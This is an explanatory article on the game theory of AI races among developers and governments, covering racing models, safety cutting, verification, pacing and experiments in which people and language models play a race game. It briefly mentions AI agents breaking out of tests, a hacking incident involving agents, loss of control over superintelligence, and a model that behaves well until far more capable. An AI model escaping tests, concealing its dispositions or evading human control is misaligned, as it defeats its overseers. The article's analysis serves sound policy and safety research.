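# Cooperation between rival AI developers and governments, and how it depends on foresight

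## What does cooperation between AI rivals mean, and where does foresight come in?

Cooperation between AI rivals means that companies or governments competing to build advanced artificial intelligence agree to limit, share or check part of what they do. The subject draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on the history of arms control. It is urgent because many people who build and study AI expect future systems to match humans at most intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and then far exceed them (superintelligence). Whoever builds such a system first could gain a great deal, but everyone would face the dangers, which include war, misuse and the loss of human control over the systems. A company or government that wants to move carefully may therefore hurry anyway, because it expects a rival to hurry.

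The rivals are frontier AI developers and the governments of the United States and China. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, or Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. The difference between companies and governments matters for any deal because two American companies are subject to the same courts, while no court has authority over both Washington and Beijing.

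These parties may not all be racing, in the sense of developing AI as fast as possible regardless of the state of safety work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which would be odd if it were racing. However, their evidence is mostly public conduct, which would look much the same if China had a secret project.

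### What rivals could do together

AI rivals can cooperate while still competing. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a company "cooperates" if it keeps its spending on safety, security and social impact at an acceptable level, and "defects" if it lets that spending fall below the level to gain speed. A cooperating company can still compete for customers and talent. Governments can cooperate in more ways than companies can, and these get harder the more a party stands to lose if its partner cheats.

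Sharing incident reports is the easiest form of cooperation. A developer tells others how a model attacked a real system or broke out of a test. In August 2026 OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluation group, each published an account of a hacking incident that involved AI agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Such a report embarrasses the developer and may lead to a lawsuit, but it hardly ever makes the developer lose its lead over rivals.

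Rivals give up somewhat more when they share safety findings. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think it makes sense to share safety research even with a rival that shares none in return, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The argument is weaker when a safety technique also makes models more capable.

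Common standards require developers to agree on what counts as safe enough and then hold back products that fail. Askell and colleagues observe that regulation, liability and the market hold drug companies to such a minimum standard. AI developers would have to set their own even though nobody can yet measure a model's expected harm with any precision.

Limits on pace, the subject of public calls for a slowdown in 2026, restrict AI progress itself. Pacing means letting capabilities grow only as fast as safety work can keep up. The extreme case is a verified pause, in which everyone stops at an agreed line and can check, by agreed methods, that the others have stopped. Rendall and colleagues ask whether anyone could verify a pause and whether states would tolerate the monitoring. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware,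 which would make any pause harder to enforce the longer it lasted.

A joint project, in which rivals pool their most advanced work in one international body, is the hardest form of cooperation. Its models are the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946, which proposed international control of atomic energy but were never adopted.

*Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Karp and colleagues' record of a 2019 meeting of AI developers and policy researchers, repeats earlier advice to begin with concrete, low-stakes matters, so that later agreements can build on precedents and working channels of communication. This advice seems sound but limited. A government that exchanged incident reports with its rival for five years would learn little about whether that rival would hide a large training run.

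### Two games with the same four outcomes

Suppose two parties each choose between holding back and racing. Each party then faces four possible outcomes, and four letters stand for what they are worth to it:

- T: it advances while the rival holds back (the "temptation").
- C: both hold back.
- R: both race.
- S: it holds back while the rival advances (the "sucker's payoff").

Everything depends on the order of the four. In a prisoner's dilemma each party does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. With T=4, C=3, R=2 and S=1, and Party 1's payoff first in each cell:

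| Prisoner's dilemma | Party 2 holds back | Party 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Party 1 races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

We can predict where the parties will end up by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either party can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. Nor are the two outcomes in which only one party races, because the party holding back can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by racing too. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each party 2 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual restraint.

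Swapping the top two values, so that C=4 and T=3, gives an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each party prefers to hold back if and only if it expects the other to.

| Assurance game | Party 2 holds back | Party 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Party 1 races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, since a party that breaks away lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, since a party that stops alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 1. (A third equilibrium exists if the parties may choose at random.) Although neither party gains by cheating on mutual restraint, both may still race because each expects the other to.

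Officials sometimes rank outcomes this way. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), a classic article on why states arm against each other, reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain if it built alone and be much worse off if Russia built alone. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted some money. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but it left out the case in which neither side built.

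Which of the two games describes AI? The answer that Abraham and colleagues give at RAND, an American research organisation, turns on one comparison. In their model the first country to reach AGI gets a prize A and the second a smaller prize B. If one country races while the other holds back, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. And if anybody races, both countries pay a shared cost, here k, for the added danger. Racing against a rival that holds back then gains a country (½ − x)(A − B) and costs it k. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma; if the cost is larger, it is an assurance game. Some invented numbers show how little has to change. Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be one quarter, so that the gain from racing is 20:

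| Shared cost k | T | C | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 10 | Assurance game |

The two rows differ only in the danger; the prize, the rivalry and the odds are the same. The model makes the questionable assumption that a single racer creates all of the danger, so once a rival races, a country's own caution doesn't make it any safer. If a second racer added to the danger, holding back alone would make more sense. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work might change.

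Others put AI firmly in the second row. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely losing control of the winning system must be to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance is enough, and if it would be ninety-nine times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. A reader objected that leaders may not weigh the outcomes this way. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing might think winning is almost as good as losing control is bad, and the required chance then rises towards one half.

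The essay also answers the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that holding back is intolerable because nobody can retaliate once a rival has switched on a superintelligence. The essay replies that how bad it is to lose does not affect which game the parties are in. This is correct, since the type of game depends on whether T exceeds C, not on S. But how bad it is to lose does affect how confident a party must be that its rival will hold back. If the numbers in the assurance table are treated as real values, and p is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so a party should hold back only if p is above one half. If S is lowered from 1 to −7, to represent a defeat with no recovery, p must exceed nine tenths, a level of confidence that few governments have ever had in a rival.

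Jervis argued that fear of being exploited does the most to drive states apart, and that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. He listed five factors that make cooperation more likely: a higher payoff from mutual cooperation (C), a smaller loss from being exploited (S), a smaller gain from exploiting the other side (T), a worse outcome when neither side cooperates (R), and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. Four decades later, Askell and colleagues arrived at the same five factors for companies.

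### Why willing parties still fail

In a security dilemma, as Jervis describes it, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever Britain intended. Similarly, a government may build an AI system to find flaws in its own software so that it can repair them, but the system will find flaws in a rival's software just as well. According to *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. That second condition is a problem for AI, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is used for defence or attack.

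In a commitment problem, by contrast, the parties may understand each other perfectly, but a deal that both want now still fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. James Fearon made this a standard explanation of war in 1995, and Robert Powell developed it in 2006, emphasizing large, rapid shifts in power. A state about to grow much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. The AI example is breakout, a secret advance by a party that has promised restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length a 2024 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a treaty would be extremely unstable for this reason. A party that got a few months ahead near the threshold of superintelligence might gain a permanent advantage, so the temptation to break the treaty, and the fear that others would, are strongest when the treaty matters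 most. Inspectors can ease a security dilemma by showing what a rival is doing today, but they help with a commitment problem only if they catch the breach while the other side can still respond.

### Three kinds of foresight

All of these arguments rest on forecasts, and the forecasts concern different things.

One thing to foresee is the technology and its dangers. In the RAND model, the forecast of the cost, k, determines which game the parties believe they are playing. The model gives both countries the same forecast, but real governments may disagree. Suppose one puts the cost at 10 and the other at 30. The optimist races regardless. The pessimist, seeing this, can choose between a payoff of 30 for racing and 10 for holding back, so it races too, even though it considers the outcome half as good as mutual restraint. A single optimist is therefore enough to make both race, and a correct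 warning does little good until both sides believe it and each knows that the other does.

Each side also has to forecast what its rival will do. In an assurance game, the best choice depends entirely on this forecast, which can be self-fulfilling. Jervis lists reasons a hunter might doubt the others even though all prefer the stag: they might misunderstand the situation, act on impulse, or distrust someone in the group themselves. Voicing such doubts makes the others more likely to defect. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of an AI race could have this effect and push China into a contest it has not yet joined.

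The last kind concerns whether an arrangement will still suit its parties later. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that new opportunities and dangers arise even when the leaders stay the same. A limit on computing power might suit two governments while training AI takes enormous data centres, but suit neither once one of them finds a method that needs less computing power. Parties that foresee such a change may refuse to sign, or may sign and start preparing for the agreement to end.

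### The distance between the rivals in December 2026

By public measures, the leading developers were close together in late 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives scores of 23 October from the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi is also the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. Using another index from the same firm, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, but paying customers had already been using the model for twelve days, so the company itself was about 52 days behind at launch. Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group,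 finds an average of four months for open-weight models since January, and *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Counting unreleased models could widen any of these gaps. The value of a few months' lead depends on how much AI is speeding up its own development. Rendall and colleagues say AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, and think this is arguably the early stage of a cycle in which each generation of systems helps to build the next.

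## Why would a developer that fears disaster still cut safety?

In the games above, each party either races or holds back, but developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models that choice. In the model, every team knows it will lose everything if the first AI causes a disaster, yet the teams still take risks that each would refuse if it had no rivals.

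### Paying for speed with safety

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

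A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company with no ill will towards anyone would still have a high e if coming second were commercially worthless.

The number μ sets how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. That is enough to bring the weakest possible team level with the strongest if μ is 1, but it makes little difference if μ is 10.

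Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because an AI company may know its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. The teams then all reason alike and choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, while letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The team therefore gains εse/μ.
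- If the team was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The team therefore loses ε/n.

At high levels of safety, a team gains more than it loses by cutting safety, so it cuts. As safety (s) falls, the gain shrinks, because a win is worth less when it is more likely to end in disaster. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), which makes the risk of disaster 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

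Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 will therefore choose s = 0.5 and face a 50% risk of disaster. If both choose s = 1, each expects a payoff of 0.5. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 wins 59.5% of the time and expects 0.536, so both teams cut. Once both reach 0.5, each expects only 0.25, half of what it expected when both were fully safe, and is no more likely to win. Neither gains by changing its safety level alone, since moving to 0.4 would give it 0.238 and moving to 0.6 would give it 0.243.

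Next, suppose each team knows only its own capability, x. The less capable a team is, the more risk it has to take to have a chance of winning. In equilibrium, a team's safety is x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. The most capable team always wins, so the risk-taking doesn't change the result. The risk of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) when it is above.

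In the final case, every team knows every team's capability. Only the gap Δ between the best team and the second best matters, because the leader must cut its safety just far enough that the second team doesn't want to overtake it. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can match it by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can keep without being overtaken. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can keep a safety level of only 0.3. The average gap is μ/(n + 1), so the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. For larger μ the risk has an extra term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), because a lead greater than e can't raise safety above 1.

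Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following risks of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams nearly always make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak.

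Surprisingly, the risk in the model is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an added reason to gamble. Later work on information about rivals has examined whether this holds outside the model. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the value of μ for AI.

### What the model takes for granted

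Each team in the model chooses once and can't respond to what its rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) classes the model as a static game for this reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, firms can change speed at any time. Armstrong and his co-authors describe a gradual process in which each team cuts safety a little in response to the others' cuts, but they calculate only where it ends. If teams could see and punish each other's cuts, they might never start cutting.

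The worst results also require a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for focusing on such races, when advanced AI may support several coexisting products, and for ignoring users' expectations and regulators' scrutiny. In the 2013 model, a market with room for several winners has a low e, and two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1 run no risk if they know nothing of each other's capabilities. The AI market of 2026, where several companies sell models of similar quality, looks more like a market with several winners. However, a company that expects the first superintelligence to settle matters permanently will act as if e were 1, regardless of today's market.

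In the model, safety only lowers a developer's score, which is doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that releasing risky models could damage users' trust and a company's reputation, so careful work may pay for itself over time. Suppose each unit of safety lowered the score by only half a point because customers made up the rest. This would have the same effect as doubling μ, and the 50% risk in the table's first row would fall to zero. But reputation protects users only from failures they can see, and an AI model that behaves well until it is far more capable would sell well in the meantime.

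The model also assumes, less obviously, that a disaster hurts every team equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points this out in restating the model. A team would have less reason to try to finish first if it kept something when a rival's AI went wrong, as it would after a scandal or an industrial accident. The assumption fits human extinction well but poorly describes most AI failures seen so far.

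### Races with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a series of rounds. In each round, a player chooses SAFE, which has a cost and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, v. Each round brings in some market income, and the player that finishes first wins a large prize. A player that always chooses UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, and one that chooses it half the time runs half that risk.

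Han's group used evolutionary game theory, in which a population of players copies whichever strategies earn the most, rather than assuming that players calculate an equilibrium. Some players always act safely, and others always act unsafely. A third kind starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move, a strategy that has often sustained cooperation in other repeated games.

The results depend on how near the prize is. When it is near and far larger than the income from any one round, the market income can be ignored and the payoffs are simple. Take a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and v = 1.5, values that the authors use. Two safe players then average 50 per round each. Two unsafe players average 75(1 − p) each, and a single unsafe player averages 150(1 − p) while its safe rival gets almost nothing. In the letters used earlier for the four outcomes:

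| Risk p | T | C | R | S | What spreads | What pays the group best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 120 | 50 | 60 | 0 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 0.7 | 45 | 50 | 22.5 | 0 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 0.9 | 15 | 50 | 7.5 | 0 | Safe | Safe |

The group does best by playing safe when p exceeds 1 − 1/v, which is 0.33 here. But safety spreads through the population only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78. The range between these two thresholds is called the dilemma zone. In the row for 0.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the row for 0.7, it is an assurance game, in which nobody gains by cheating a safe partner. Unsafe play still spreads there because a player who is equally likely to meet either kind of opponent earns more by being unsafe, since 45 + 22.5 is more than 50 + 0.

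Regulation helps in the dilemma zone. When the risk is higher, safety spreads by itself and rules against unsafe play are unnecessary. When it is lower, such rules do harm, because both players would be better off taking the risk. With more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows and the zone where safety spreads by itself disappears, because a single reckless team is enough to win the race. When the prize is remote, players depend on their income from each round and safe strategies take over, sometimes even where the risk is so low that everyone would earn more by playing unsafely. The paper suggests encouraging risk-taking in such cases.

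This advice needs care because "welfare" in these models is the racers' average payoff, which leaves out everyone outside the race. The paper's results for the near prize hold even when the racers share the damage, but a regulator who counted outsiders would draw the boundaries elsewhere. The regulator would also have to know the risk, the speed gained by cutting corners and the distance to the prize. According to the paper, such things are hard to predict before a technology is in wide use and hard to act on afterwards.

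Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a rule that would work without this knowledge. Before the race, two players may promise each other to be safe, and the promise binds only if both make it. If one breaks it, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down as punishment, though a partner that does this may lose some speed too. A player that declines to promise may take risks freely. This reduced unsafe play in the dilemma zone more than punishment alone did, and it left useful risk-taking alone. They attribute this to agreements helping safe players recognise unsafe ones and punish those who break their word. In the model, though, a player sees a breach in the next round and can slow the offender. An AI company may not learn of a breach for months, and it has few ways to slow a rival.

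Whether developers cut safety also depends on who competes with whom. In the basic model, every player is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed the players in networks instead. A square grid, where each player has four rivals, changed almost nothing. In networks where a few players have very many rivals and most have few, unsafe play fell sharply. The paper suggests that regulators could influence the whole population by focusing on the well-connected few. This is encouraging for the wider AI industry, which has thousands of small firms around a few large ones. It applies less to the frontier, where a handful of developers all compete directly with one another.

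### More companies, or richer ones

In Armstrong's model, teams can't decline to build AI. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn asked whether firms would take part if they thought the result would probably be bad for them. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI will be catastrophic once it arrives.

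When more firms share the same total industry resources, each firm puts a larger share of its own resources into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

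Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, that a catastrophe is worth −300 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The expected value of winning is then 60 − 120 = −60, so every firm would prefer a world in which nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while others race expects −120. If joining gives it a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects −120 + 15 = −105, so it joins. This is how an executive can sincerely warn that AI may be catastrophic, ask for regulation that binds everyone, and spend billions on building it. The calculation assumes that the firm's entry doesn't make catastrophe more likely. A firm large enough to make the race noticeably more dangerous might do better to stay out.

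The paper also suggests that limiting developers' computing power could backfire when only a few companies are racing. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk of catastrophe only when the number of firms is above the same critical number. Below it they lower the risk, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. The paper finds more promise, in some settings, in mergers, a cautious publicly funded project, and credible commitments. If one firm can convince the others that it will go slowly, they slow down too. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes an opposite danger, in which firms may release products too late because each waits to learn from its rivals' mistakes. It finds that a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

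### People and language models play the race

Models show what would happen if players responded to incentives in a certain way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually respond. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 338 entered the main analysis, and matched them in pairs to play rival companies. Each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If both chose safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or half that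 in a tie.

Playing unsafely was risky only for players who won or tied. They could lose all their earnings, with a probability equal to the share of rounds they had played unsafely multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. People chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%, although the researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group. People's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played.

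The game's rules may explain part of this. Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe tie and earn 59 units each. A player who is unsafe in just one round against an always-safe rival wins instead, and takes on only a ninth of the risk faced by a player who is unsafe in every round. That player can expect to earn about 103 units when the risk for constant unsafe play is 60%, and about 99 when it is 90%, so raising that risk barely reduces the reward for a single unsafe round.

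The rival's last move did predict unsafe play. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development more than doubled if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead, a finding that gave the paper its title. This second finding is less certain. It comes from a test run after the planned tests had failed, and it applies to rounds that followed safe play by both sides. It is barely statistically significant by the usual standard if the analysis includes players' first moves (p = 0.048) and not significant if it excludes them (p = 0.113). The estimate has the opposite sign for players who had just chosen unsafe development while their rival stayed safe. The paper describes these results as associations that may not be causal.

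*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which both researchers from the human experiment also worked on, tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came close to the human figure of 56%, and Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People's play covered all eleven patterns that the researchers identified, while most models kept to a narrow set of them. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, with about half of its games fitting none of the eleven. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, but it barely helped predict the choices of GPT-5-nano, which depended more on the gap between the players.

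Small wording changes could outweigh all this. Describing the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised a model's rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model may also fail to follow the game. When the researchers questioned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model outside the main seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The theory would suggest that unsafe play rises steadily with the number of rivals. It did not in races with three to five players, though the payoffs also changed with the number of players. The models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, and these results are better evidence of how models respond to prompts than of how companies race.

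The human results are a better guide to real developers, but still a rough one. The participants played for about twenty minutes for a bonus of at most £5. They could see their exact risk and their rival's every move, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it. A developer must guess the risk and much of what its rivals are doing. It would also bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, which should make it less careful than the participants were, although staff, customers and courts press it to be more careful. The finding most likely to apply to developers is that people respond to a reckless rival by becoming reckless themselves, since experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma have often found the same pattern. The *International AI Safety Report* found in January 2025 that direct studies of how much AI developers invest in safety were lacking. Without such studies,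 nobody can say how much speed a developer gains by cutting safety, which every model here depends on.

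## When would self-interest alone make rivals slow down?

Most of the games so far are played once, but real developers choose again with every model they train. Each can punish a rival later for what it does now, which gives even a selfish developer a reason to slow down.

### Restraint under threat

Suppose two rivals each promise to hold back for as long as the other does, and to race for ever after any breach. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The threat is believable, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives to the next round's payoff compared with today's. In the letters used earlier:

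- A party that always holds back gets C in every round, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total.
- A party that breaks its promise gets T once and R in every later round, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good as cheating when δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R). Here δ is the weight a side gives the next round relative to the current one, T is its payoff from racing while its rival holds back, C is its payoff when both hold back, and R is its payoff when both race. In the prisoner's dilemma (T=4, C=3, R=2), the threshold is 0.5, because a cheat gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round. In the assurance game, T is lower than C, so the condition always holds and neither side needs to threaten the other.

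The threat stops working if both parties know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a breach in the final round, so both race then. A breach in the round before therefore brings no extra punishment, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The AI race has no known last round, but it could end suddenly if one side won for good, after which no punishment would matter. If the chance of this in each round is q, the weight on the future falls from δ to δ(1 − q). With δ = 0.95, cooperation holds when q = 0.3, which gives a weight of 0.665, but fails when q = 0.5, which gives 0.475.

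A round here means the time a party needs to notice a breach and respond. If the 0.95 and the 30% are yearly figures, the combined figure is 0.665 for parties that can respond within a year. For parties that need two years, it is 0.665², or 0.44, and the same deal fails. Slow detection therefore hurts a deal in the same way as a belief that the race will end soon.

This formula leaves out one benefit of cheating: it may improve the cheat's odds of winning for good. Abraham and colleagues include this benefit in a repeated version of their model, where AGI may arrive in any round and a lone racer is more likely to get it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, the prizes were 100 and 20 and the shared cost was 10. If the countries also earn 4, 3 or 2 in each round before AGI arrives, as in the simple game, the grim trigger works as long as AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in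 any given round. If the shared cost is only 5, the limit falls to about 30%. Countries that see little danger in racing can therefore keep a deal only while they also think AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

### Staying level with safety

The danger of racing is a fixed cost in that model. In the one that Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, it depends on how far AI has got ahead of safety work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for pacing, and they asked when two profit-maximising firms would do it without a government. The model has four parts:

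- **Capability.** Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total of its past progress. The higher of the two capabilities is the frontier.
- **Safety.** A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1.
- **Hazard.** There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.
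- **Profit.** A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β.

A pause does not remove the danger at once, because models that are already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other advance to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides how far above the threshold to go before it stops and waits.

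Which pattern would two firms prefer if they were level with each other and exactly at the threshold? If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β), with no danger. A profit that grows at a steady rate is worth today's profit divided by the discount rate r minus the growth rate, and a constant hazard λ works like an addition to r. So:

- pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times today's profit;
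- racing is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) times today's profit.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by waiting for safety. If α − β is 0.10 a year and g is 0.6, profits grow by 10% a year in a race and 6% at a safe pace, so both firms prefer pacing once the hazard exceeds 4% a year. A hazard of 4% a year means a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years. Where the hazard rises during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. More patient firms have a higher effective hazard because they give more weight to the dangerous later years.

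The faster safety work moves, the less firms give up by slowing down. With g at 0.8, they prefer pacing once the hazard reaches 2% a year, while with g at 0.2 it must reach 8%. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the gap between the firms' progress and safety work, racing can remain stable even when safety work moves almost as fast as the firms, because the gap then grows slowly.

What both firms prefer is a separate question from what each will do when it cannot control the other. For that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's speed is its best reply from every position, including those where one firm is ahead. They find two cutoffs. The last column uses α = 0.25 and β = 0.15, which keeps α − β at 0.10:

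| Effective hazard | Which profile is stable | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 4% a year |
| Between the cutoffs | Both | 4% to 10% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 10% a year |

The lower cutoff is the point where joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same to the firms, because any firm can race and get at least what it would get if both raced. Its rival cannot go faster, so the danger is the same as if both raced, and the racing firm's profit is at least as high. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either firm can gain by breaking a pacing deal.

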